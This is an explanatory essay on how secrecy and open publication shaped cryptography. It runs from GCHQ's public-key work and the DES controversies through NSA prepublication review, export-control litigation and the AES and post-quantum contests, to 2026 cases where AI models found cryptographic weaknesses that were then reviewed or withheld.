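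In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that a wartime report from Bell Telephone changed his mind about whether secure communication required a shared secret. The report described a scheme in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient could subtract it because they had added it. The scheme needed no shared secret because the recipient took part in the scrambling. In January 1970, Ellis wrote an internal paper proving that something similar was possible for enciphered messages, though he couldn't find a practical method.

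Two younger colleagues found solutions. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks devised a method that relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. Malcolm Williamson later found a simple way for two people to create a shared key in public. Suppose the two people openly agree to raise 3 to some power, divide by 17 and keep only the remainder.

- The first person secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder of 3⁶, which is 15.
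- The second secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 3⁷, which is 11.
- The first raises 11 to the power 6, the second raises 15 to the power 7, and both get a remainder of 8.

The 8 is their key. To get it, an eavesdropper who has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11 would have to work backwards to find the 6 or the 7. That is easy with numbers this small but infeasible with numbers hundreds of digits long.

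GCHQ kept all of this secret, but American academics discovered it independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in June 1976 and Williamson's method that November. Ralph Merkle, who had worked on the same problem separately as a student at Berkeley, joined Hellman's group. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described RSA, a close relative of Cocks's method. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but still regarded their technique as classified.

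GCHQ revealed its part only in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died, as Schneier (1998) recounts in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. Its secrecy had prevented copying, but other people still came up with the same idea independently.

### A public cipher with secret reasons

In 1973 and 1974, the National Bureau of Standards asked for proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. It required that the cipher's security depend only on keeping the key secret, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. IBM submitted a cipher that had grown out of its work on cash machines, and in 1977 a version of it became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Anyone could read how DES worked, but neither IBM nor the government would explain why its designers had built it that way.

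Critics worried about the length of the key, which had 56 bits (binary digits). That allows about 72 quadrillion keys, and an attacker with enough chips could simply try them all. A machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, would get through every key in the following times:

| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 48 bits | Under 5 minutes |
| 56 bits | 20 hours |
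| 64 bits | About 7 months |

Diffie and Hellman thought a key-searching machine would cost $20 million, and only $200,000 ten years later. Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, put the cost about ten times higher and doubted that anyone would build one. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977), in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*, record that most of the mathematicians at a September 1976 meeting considered 56-bit keys acceptable for business, although 64 bits would have been better.

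The NSA was partly responsible for the short key. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a classified history that the agency later released in part, describes 56 bits as a compromise between the 48 the NSA had wanted and the 64 IBM had started from. Bobby Inman, the agency's director from 1977, has since told Stanford Magazine that the aim was to protect people and companies from everyone except a country making a dedicated effort to break the codes. In 1979, however, he publicly called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it, which is hard to reconcile with the bargaining over the key.

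The other worry was about the cipher's eight tables, known as S-boxes. Each turns six bits into four, and without them DES would be easy to break. At the 1976 meeting, Neil Sloane of Bell Labs observed that the numbers in the tables didn't look random. Tuchman agreed that they weren't. He said IBM had chosen them to make the cipher stronger but had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles", which the NSA had asked it not to reveal. The attacks IBM had tried on its own cipher were also classified.

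This alarmed people who had to rely on the standard. John Scantlin's company, Lexar, wanted to use DES for large money transfers and had analysed the tables itself. He said the more work they did, the more uneasy they became about a possible trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages without the key. Hellman wanted IBM and the NSA to publish everything, while Sloane wanted random tables. Robert Morris, also of Bell Labs, thought well-designed tables must be better than random ones but was still shocked that nobody would discuss the design.

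### What the tables were for

Coppersmith (1994), one of the IBM designers, published the rules behind the tables in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He revealed that by 1974 his team had known about a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had built DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack.

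An attacker using this method gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The key alters both messages in the same way, so the difference between their inputs to one of the cipher's tables doesn't depend on the key. If a given input difference often produces a particular output difference, the attacker can trace a likely pattern of differences through the cipher's sixteen rounds of scrambling and use the pairs that fit it to deduce the key.

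One of IBM's rules said that for any difference going in, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs could produce the same difference coming out. A guess about one table would therefore be right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules forced any pattern to pass through many tables, at least 1.6 per round on average. The attacker has to predict about 12 rounds, or 19 tables, so if the guesses are independent the pattern holds with a probability of at most

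(1/4)¹⁹ ≈ 1 in 275 billion

If each guess could be right half the time, the limit would be about 1 in 524,000. The random tables Sloane had asked for would not have had this protection.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered the attack and developed it publicly, estimated that breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion chosen messages. A target encrypting one megabyte a second would need about 41 years to encrypt them all. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but readers could check his rules against the published tables.

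The critics had been right about the key but wrong about the tables, though they had no good way to know this in the 1970s. The NSA's refusal to explain the tables was no evidence either way, because explaining strong tables would have revealed the attack they were designed to resist, and explaining weak ones would have revealed the trap door. Studying the tables closely could even mislead. When the NSA commented on Lexar's analysis in 1977, it confirmed that several of the patterns Lexar had found were design rules, but didn't say what they were for. Some of the patterns that made Scantlin uneasy were there to make the cipher more secure.

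Anyone could, however, count the key's bits and estimate the cost of a search. Hellman also told the 1976 meeting he had information that the NSA had set the key's size. That gave critics a good reason to distrust the tables as well, although the tables turned out to be sound.

### Warnings to researchers

The NSA had less control over university scientists than over IBM. In July 1977, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) named Joseph Meyer wrote to the society, which published much of the new research. He warned that publishing articles on encryption might break arms export regulations, and pointed to journal issues that contained Hellman's work. He gave only his home address, but reporters soon found that he worked for the NSA.

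The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that Meyer had acted on his own in writing the letter. Nobody seems to have ordered him to write it, but Johnson adds that people inside the NSA were already discussing whether to use the export rules in this way, and that Meyer was pressing for it.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he and his students could present papers as planned at Cornell University that October. Schwartz found that neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented them from publishing unclassified research on cryptography. The Arms Export Control Act was less clear. On a broad reading, giving a talk on an algorithm might count as exporting arms, though a prosecution might well fail under the First Amendment. Schwartz concluded that they could publish. He told Hellman that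 Stanford would defend him in court, but could not pay his fine or serve a jail sentence for him if he lost.

Three days before the conference, Schwartz advised against letting the students speak, because Stanford might struggle to justify paying their legal bills and a long case would hurt them more than it would hurt a tenured professor. Merkle and Stephen Pohlig at first wanted to present anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman read their papers, and the government did nothing.

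Hellman had earlier tried to avoid this kind of conflict. He told Schwartz that he had asked NSA staff which areas of research to stay away from, and that they wouldn't say. Their refusal meant that even a willing researcher couldn't cooperate, but it made some sense, because a list of forbidden topics would have shown where the agency's methods or weaknesses lay. The NSA lecturer gave a similar reason for not saying whether the agency could break DES, because "no" would put an upper limit on its abilities and "yes" a lower one.

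In 1978 the government used a firmer legal tool, the secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university had applied for a patent through an affiliated foundation in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The penalty for disobeying was two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Wallerstein reports that the office gave no reason, set no end date and did not say whether Davida could appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle also received an order, for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

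Both sets of inventors protested, and the press took up their cases. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's that October. Such orders applied only to people who sought patents, so a professor who published an idea straight away was harder to stop than one who first applied for a patent.

The NSA also tried to monitor the field through research grants. It reviewed a proposal from Rivest to the National Science Foundation and did not object, and the grant helped produce RSA. According to an internal history, the proposal's wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Rivest may not have been able to be more specific, since he had not yet discovered RSA.

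### What secrecy did for security

The length of the government's lead varied a great deal.

| Idea | Known in secret | Published openly | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| The method behind RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Creating a shared key in public | Williamson's report, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |
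| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Sean Murphy, 1990 | About 16 years |

Williamson had his idea well before he wrote the report, so three months understates that lead.

Differential cryptanalysis is the strongest example in favor of secrecy. The attack works on many ciphers, and designers who hadn't heard of it could easily build one that was vulnerable. The Japanese telephone company NTT did so with a cipher called FEAL, which Bert den Boer broke in 1988 using some of the same ideas. For more than a decade the NSA could probably exploit mistakes of this kind, while DES protected American users against the attack without revealing it. The public record doesn't show how much foreign traffic the agency read this way. Secrecy also left everyone who relied on a cipher like FEAL vulnerable, and that could include an ally's banks as well as an enemy's army.

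The lead on public-key methods seems to have been much less useful. *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* omits any applications by design, so GCHQ may have found some, but *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011) reports that Ellis once told Diffie, "You did more with it than we did". As late as 1981, the NSA lecturer doubted that the technique was "a wave of the future". He complained that the keys would have to be about 1,000 bits long and that an impostor could easily send out a key in someone else's name. These were real problems, but a small closed group had little incentive to solve them because governments, unlike businesses connecting computers to strangers, already had couriers and other secure ways to deliver keys.

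Inman also told Stanford Magazine that the harm to national security was smaller than he had feared, because the academics' ideas spread much more slowly than he had expected and less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected. The 1981 lecture also described a slow start, with no rush to buy equipment even though a government-endorsed standard was available. Export controls may have contributed to the slow adoption, so it doesn't prove that the restrictions were pointless. But Inman now says that if he faced the same choice again, he would ask how quickly researchers could get good encryption into use. He cites the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of how weak civilian security can harm a country.

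Hellman still thinks he would have done most of what he did, but he admits that he was following his ego at the time and looking for reasons afterwards. He says he might have followed his ego and published even if his discovery had been as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

### What it did to trust

The damage to trust is easier to see. The NSA had helped produce a cipher with strong tables, yet many of the people best able to judge it suspected sabotage. The timing was bad because congressional inquiries had recently exposed abuses by American intelligence agencies. Reason's *Data Privacy* pointed out that the presidential directive establishing the NSA was still classified.

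The Senate committee tried to settle the matter much as filtered transparency is meant to work. Its staff interviewed people at the NSA, IBM and elsewhere, read more than 200 pages of documents and wrote a classified study. In a short public summary, the committee cleared the NSA of tampering with the design and reported that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". The first finding fits what Coppersmith later published. The second was accurate but left out the NSA's attempt to get a 48-bit key. Neither finding came with evidence that a sceptical mathematician could check, and Johnson admits that the investigation did little to quiet the academics.

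The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also found no government harassment of researchers, but it warned that vague federal rules were creating uncertainty that harmed creative work. Inman first sought clearer and tougher rules. His lawyers drafted a bill for a government board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years. Anyone who disobeyed could be imprisoned for up to five years. The Carter administration and Congress both wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over commercial technology, and the bill did not become law. Without a law to compel researchers, Inman tried to persuade them to show the NSA their papers before publication.

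## Did voluntary review before publication work in cryptography?

Under prepublication review, an author submits a paper to an authority that may ask for changes or a delay before it appears. An internal NSA panel told Inman that academic papers were already doing serious damage, and offered him three options: do nothing, ask for a new law, or persuade companies and universities to cooperate. Inman preferred a law to voluntary review, but he failed to get one. A law might not have helped much. Hellman told Stanford Magazine that the First Amendment would have made it hard to stop researchers from speaking, and that they could have given a hundred talks about a discovery before sending it to a journal.

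Inman had also gone to California to find out why academics cared about cryptography. As far as he knew, the only early buyers of encryption apart from governments were drug dealers. Researchers at Stanford told him that businesses would soon have networks of computers to protect, and that the government wasn't going to protect them. He still worried about foreign governments using the researchers' ideas, but he came to understand what the researchers were trying to do.

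### Strings on research grants

The NSA already had some influence over research funding. In May 1977 two of its representatives visited the National Science Foundation, which agreed to send the agency proposals for cryptographic research. According to Wallerstein, the foundation warned that it would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons.

In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA thought publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men discuss funding with the agency instead. Adleman protested because he feared his work would be classified. The foundation gave him a grant that December, on condition that he show it any results that might need classifying and withhold them for up to sixty days while it decided.

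MIT, where Rivest worked, rejected that condition. It thought the wording conflicted with its own policy and was unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptographic results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the foundation agreed on different wording. MIT was willing to show the NSA its papers but objected to a formal duty to wait for permission, a position compatible with voluntary review.

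### How the 1981 system worked

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the National Science Foundation. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered making review compulsory for every paper on cryptography, with the NSA deciding what counted as cryptography. They rejected this partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. None had sought a security clearance for the work, so the NSA couldn't show them its best evidence. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

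In 1981 the group recommended a trial of the following procedure:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies and decides which areas of research the system covers.
2. It invites authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal.
3. It replies promptly and may ask for changes, cuts or a delay, explaining its reasons "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five, two of them chosen by the director of the NSA and three by the president's science adviser.
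5. The author and the journal decide what to publish.

The system set no penalty for an author who refused to submit a paper or ignored the NSA's advice, but the export rules that had worried Stanford's lawyer were still in force. The appeal committee was less independent than it looked, because the executive branch chose all five members. An author without a clearance might also be asked to cut a passage without being told enough to judge whether the request was reasonable.

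George Davida, whose invention the government had put under a secrecy order in 1978, was the only member of the study group to vote against the plan. In a minority report, he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that the government needed controls.

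### Two objections in 46 papers

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a substantial share of a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It raised national security concerns about two of them, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended.

The NSA was less happy with the system itself. It disliked the precedent, and because it reviewed papers at the same time as the journals, it worried that referees and colleagues might already have copies by the time it objected. Its greatest fear was a "blockbuster" paper, a radical advance that might slip through and do serious damage. It expected this danger to grow as companies took an interest and more researchers entered the field.

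A simple calculation supports the NSA's worry about growth. Suppose that anyone who makes a dangerous discovery would agree to keep it quiet with probability q, and that m groups make the same discovery independently. The discovery stays secret with probability

qᵐ

If q is 0.9, one group keeps the secret 90% of the time, but three groups all keep it only 73% of the time, and ten groups only 35%. Voluntary review can therefore work well among a few dozen colleagues but fail in a larger field whose members are just as cooperative.

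Wallerstein was careful not to recommend the system for other sciences, because cryptography had few researchers, few troublesome papers and an agency that understood the subject from using it every day. He wrote for a National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. In 1982 the panel concluded that most university research should be unrestricted. It allowed limited controls only where a technology was moving quickly from science to use, had direct military applications, would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit, and was not available from other countries with weaker controls.

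### How the system faded

The review system lasted about a decade. Inman says it "fell apart" as people found more uses for cryptography, which meant more authors, more employers and more reasons to publish.

A 1989 case showed how little a voluntary promise not to publish could guarantee. Ralph Merkle, Hellman's former student, had designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, at Xerox. Xerox sent his paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who believed that cryptography should be public, and Gilmore posted it to an online discussion group. In 1982, the NSA had feared that reviewers might leak papers in much this way. Merkle presented the ciphers openly at a conference in 1990.

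Publication also helped test the ciphers. By 1991 Biham and Shamir had used differential cryptanalysis to break a version of Khafre. If the paper had stayed secret, Xerox might have sold a weak cipher to customers who had no way of knowing it was weak.

A compulsory secrecy order had also failed two years earlier. Shamir and two colleagues in Israel, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, had devised a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that identifies them. In January 1987 the US Patent Office, at the Army's request, issued a secrecy order on their patent application. They had already described the work at conferences in several countries, and the government withdrew the order within days. Some cryptographers believed that the NSA had helped get it withdrawn.

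If they were right, relations had improved considerably since 1978. The review system probably helped by giving academics and the NSA a way to discuss a paper without lawyers. The 1989 case suggests that this goodwill extended only to people who had accepted voluntary review, which Gilmore had not.

There is little sign that the system kept anything important secret for long, though its successes would be harder to see than its failures, since a paper that an author quietly withdrew would leave few traces. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* concludes that the system failed even to slow research, and that this failure helped the NSA with its other job, protecting the country. In the 1990s, for example, criminals copied the identities of mobile phones, largely so that drug dealers could make anonymous calls. Phone companies stopped this with cryptographic checks, which depended on widespread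 civilian knowledge of cryptography.

The direct burden also seems small, at least for the 44 papers that raised no concerns. Delay can do more harm when a paper describes a flaw that somebody needs to fix. Steven Bellovin, who wrote *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, once discovered a way to feed false addresses to the system that directs internet traffic. He chose not to publish it and told only trusted colleagues and an emergency response team. The attack eventually appeared anyway, and he concluded that his silence had mainly delayed the defences against it.

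### The lattice results of November 2026

Review before release returned in 2026, when AI companies' models began to find weaknesses in cryptography. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Its replacement, post-quantum cryptography, uses other problems, many of them about lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. These problems are easy to solve with a secret key but should be hard without it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that adopted DES, has standardized two lattice methods, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

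On 16 November Anthropic gave a set of new results about lattices to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic also showed the results to the US government. On 30 November, after the experts had had two weeks with the results, Anthropic published them with proofs that a computer can check, and CIRG published its assessment the same day.

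The main result was a new attack for quantum computers, whose running time grows unusually slowly as lattices get larger. For a fixed number of structured blocks of size n in a lattice, the running time grows roughly like n raised to the power log₂ n, ignoring constants, which are enormous here. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises this from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas a running time of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

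That matters more for theory than for today's systems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the two standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even their weakest versions. Older attacks would need much less computing, and they are already far out of reach. The group nevertheless expected other researchers to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to continue switching to the new standards, use the strongest settings they could, and combine methods that rest on different mathematics.

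This went further than the 1981 system because the reviewers published their reasoning along with the results, so readers could disagree with either. Anthropic's reports of failing to find attacks were harder to check. It said it had found no better way to attack the main lattice systems with ordinary computers, which is reassuring only if it tried hard. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each.

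### The discoveries that stayed secret

Two days later, American officials announced something more serious in much less detail. In a joint statement with two other government offices, the NSA disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". It also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum methods. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight technology companies supported a faster switch.

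The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He said it concerned algorithms other than the lattice-based ones that many people had assumed the warning was about. He had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

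NIST (2026) added little that day. It said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST named no vulnerable algorithm and seemed to be discussing only the published lattice work.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

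*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private discussions had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it.

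There are conflicting accounts of the pause. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story that relies on anonymous sources, reports that all three companies have paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed such accounts. If the dates are right, Anthropic published its lattice papers during its pause, perhaps because it had finished the research earlier or because the government saw no harm in them.

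It is also unclear who made the final decision to withhold the discoveries. The companies describe a consultation, and nobody has published an order forbidding them to speak. But Whitehouse treated the secrecy as a matter for the NSA, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The NSA probably made the final decision in practice, whatever its legal powers.

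### What outsiders could work out

The warning revealed part of the secret. The NSA told operators in its guidance to find and remove several methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, and suggested a large version of RSA as a stopgap. On the day the guidance appeared, Valsorda (2026) inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. These widely used public-key methods do the same job as Diffie and Hellman's with shorter keys. Matishak and Martin note that none of the methods on the NSA's list is currently approved for those networks, so the advice to remove them doesn't prove that anyone has broken them.

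The guidance was close to the list of sensitive topics that NSA staff had refused to give Hellman in the 1970s. Officials had little choice, because people can't replace a weak method unless they know which one it is. But a rival laboratory now has a good idea of where to look for the weakness, and knows that it is likely to find it.

| | Review from 1981 | Lattice papers, 2026 | Withheld discoveries, 2026 |
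|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the result | The author, and often colleagues and referees | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Who reviewed it | The NSA, with a committee for appeals | Members of CIRG and the US government | The NSA and other officials, in secret |
| Who decided on publication | The author and the journal | Anthropic, as far as the public record shows | The companies and the government, under no published procedure |
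| What outsiders could check | The published paper, but not what the NSA had asked the author to remove | The papers, the proofs and the reviewers' reasoning | Almost nothing, beyond the fact that two companies and two governments agree |

Two or three companies can keep a secret more easily than dozens of professors can, and they may find it harder to refuse the NSA. VandeHei reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several AI models, so a company that defied the NSA over a paper might worry about its next product. An academic in 1981 had a published procedure and a committee to appeal to, but the AI companies have neither, at least in public.

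The case for withholding an attack is still stronger now than for most of the papers the NSA reviewed in the 1980s. Those papers were mostly about designing or understanding ciphers, whereas a practical attack on today's encryption could expose banks and private messages before people finished switching to a safer system. Spies could also use the attack to read messages they had already recorded, which switching wouldn't protect. Anthropic's choices fit this distinction. It published an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard that nobody had deployed, and a lattice attack that nobody can carry out, but withheld weaknesses in systems that people use.

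Secrecy has drawbacks here too. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke. Everyone else has been working from hints. He fears that panic will push organisations into a rushed upgrade that breaks important systems, and Reuters reports that the announcement made the price of bitcoin fall sharply. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. Outsiders can't tell, but an agency that both breaks codes and decides what the public may learn about broken codes has a conflict of interest, as the NSA did with DES.

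The secret may not last long either. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within months, and they note that laboratories outside the United States also do research. Corson's panel would have asked whether another country could supply the same knowledge. By that test, the case for secrecy weakens whenever a foreign model improves.

Davida feared that voluntary review would become compulsory. That did not happen in the 1980s, but it may yet. According to The Jerusalem Post, the NSA has sent AI companies proposed rules that would require staff to have security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the government intends these as formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

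## What did open publication do for cryptographic security and trust?

Most academic cryptographers of the 1980s followed Kerckhoffs's principle that only the key should have to stay secret. They did not think hiding a cipher made it safer. Hall and colleagues quote a blunter version from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory: "The enemy knows the system being used."

The principle is mainly practical. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a design means new machines for everyone who uses it. Many people have to know the design to build and repair those machines, and any one of them could reveal it to the enemy.

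Kerckhoffs's principle also makes public attacks a test of a cipher's quality. If a skilled attacker has the whole design and still fails, users learn something about the cipher's strength. Failure against a secret cipher is weaker evidence, because the attacker may only have failed to work out how it operated. The test depends on the attackers' skill, and publishing a cipher doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will study it.

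### How the legal restraints gave way

For most of the 1990s, American export law treated encryption as a weapon. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for the program, the academic paper and a set of instructions in English.

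Bernstein sued and won in a district court, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority held that source code was speech, because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely and other researchers can run it to test them. The licensing rules gave officials unlimited discretion over that speech. The 90-day deadline for a decision no longer applied if officials referred the case to the President, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. Oddly, the rules generally exempted printed code but not the same code on a floppy disk.

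Meanwhile, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, set out to show that the encryption the government did allow was weak. Officials had claimed that reading one message protected by DES would take a multimillion-dollar network of computers months. In July 1998 the group won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours, using a machine that had cost less than $250,000 and taken less than a year to build. This was somewhat lucky, because the machine had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. At 88 billion keys a second, trying them all would have taken nine and a half days. In January 1999, EFF (1999) reported, a search using the machine and a network of ordinary computers took less than 23 hours.

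Volunteers had already found DES keys by linking thousands of computers over the internet. Whitfield Diffie pointed out that nobody could hide such an effort, so it was useless against real secrets, whereas a single machine could work unnoticed. The group's machine cost about as much as he and Martin Hellman had forecast in the 1970s, but it was built roughly a decade later than they had predicted, and a government could have secretly built one sooner.

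The group published its chip designs only in a printed book, because putting them on the internet might have been a crime. By then the export controls did little to keep DES from foreigners. A survey in late 1997 had found it in 281 foreign products, and American companies complained that they were losing sales. In January 2000 the government let companies export most consumer encryption after a single technical review, and let anyone post source code online after notifying officials. The appeals court had withdrawn its opinion to rehear Bernstein's case, so the new rules lifted most of the restrictions before a higher court could decide whether the old rules were constitutional.

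### A contest in which everyone had to publish

Before giving up on secrecy, the government tried once more to promote a secret cipher, announcing SKIPJACK in 1993. The cipher would come inside a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper, and investigators with a court order could obtain the keys. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts study the classified design, and they reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, recalls that this changed few minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found a way to use the chip while keeping investigators out, and by 2001 the government had virtually abandoned the scheme. The experts seem to have been right about the cipher, which looked strong when the government published it in 1998, but they had examined only part of the system, and hardly anyone wanted to buy it on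 the basis of their report.

Miles Smid, who was in charge of finding a replacement for DES at NIST, concluded that outsiders would have to help choose it. NIST's *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for the Advanced Encryption Standard* (1997) required entrants to submit a complete specification, working source code, an estimate of the cipher's strength and a list of its known weaknesses. NIST also strongly encouraged them to explain their design choices, including how they had picked any tables, which IBM had refused to discuss for DES. It accepted no classified or proprietary entries, and nobody could withdraw after the deadline. The winner had to let everyone use the cipher without paying royalties.

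These terms are the nearest thing in cryptography to mandated openness. A company could stay out of the contest, but if it entered, it had to publish its full design and could not take it back. The duty covered only the finished design, so entrants could keep their notes and failed experiments private.

NIST received 21 submission packages by June 1998 and accepted 15 of them, from ten countries. At a conference that August, the designers presented their ciphers and audience members suggested attacks. NIST planned to rely on outsiders to find weaknesses, and some of the most useful were competitors. Vincent Rijmen, who had designed the Belgian entry Rijndael with Joan Daemen, helped find an attack on an Australian entry, LOKI97. Three members of the American team behind Twofish found weak keys in FROG, which came from Costa Rica. Competitors had a motive to look for flaws because eliminating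 a rival improved their own chances, and other cryptographers could check their mathematics for bias.

After eight months of public review, *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) listed major attacks on five of the 15 ciphers. NIST chose five finalists from the other ten, and in October 2000 it picked Rijndael, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. AES keys have at least 128 bits, and a machine as fast as the January 1999 network would need about 45 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

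Nobody has published a practical attack on AES since. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview made the best known attack on one weakened version 200 to 800 times faster. That version scrambles the data seven times instead of ten, and even then nobody could come close to carrying out the attack.

Smid had two worries that openness couldn't remove. The first was that the NSA might find a weakness in a candidate cipher and classify it, which would force NIST to reject the cipher without saying why. He discussed this with the NSA, but they found no good answer, and fortunately the problem never arose. The second was the nuisance of export law. At first NIST could send the entrants' code abroad only to people who promised to keep it for personal use, until foreigners wrote their own versions from the published descriptions.

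### How often the experts were wrong

NIST ran a larger contest for post-quantum methods and posted 69 complete entries in December 2017. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Daniel Bernstein, who had sued the government, counted how many had failed by November 2023. He called an entry broken if attacking its smallest version was clearly easier than searching for a 128-bit AES key, so some of the breaks still require too much computation to carry out.

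| Group of entries | Number | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round entries | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken when the first round ended | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Of those 48, the ones NIST kept | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Of those 48, the ones NIST dropped | 20 | 2 (10%) |

About a year of public attack removed 21 weak designs and roughly halved the proportion of weak ones. This gave users a lot of protection, but someone who picked a surviving design at random would still have had a one-in-four chance of choosing a cipher that later failed.

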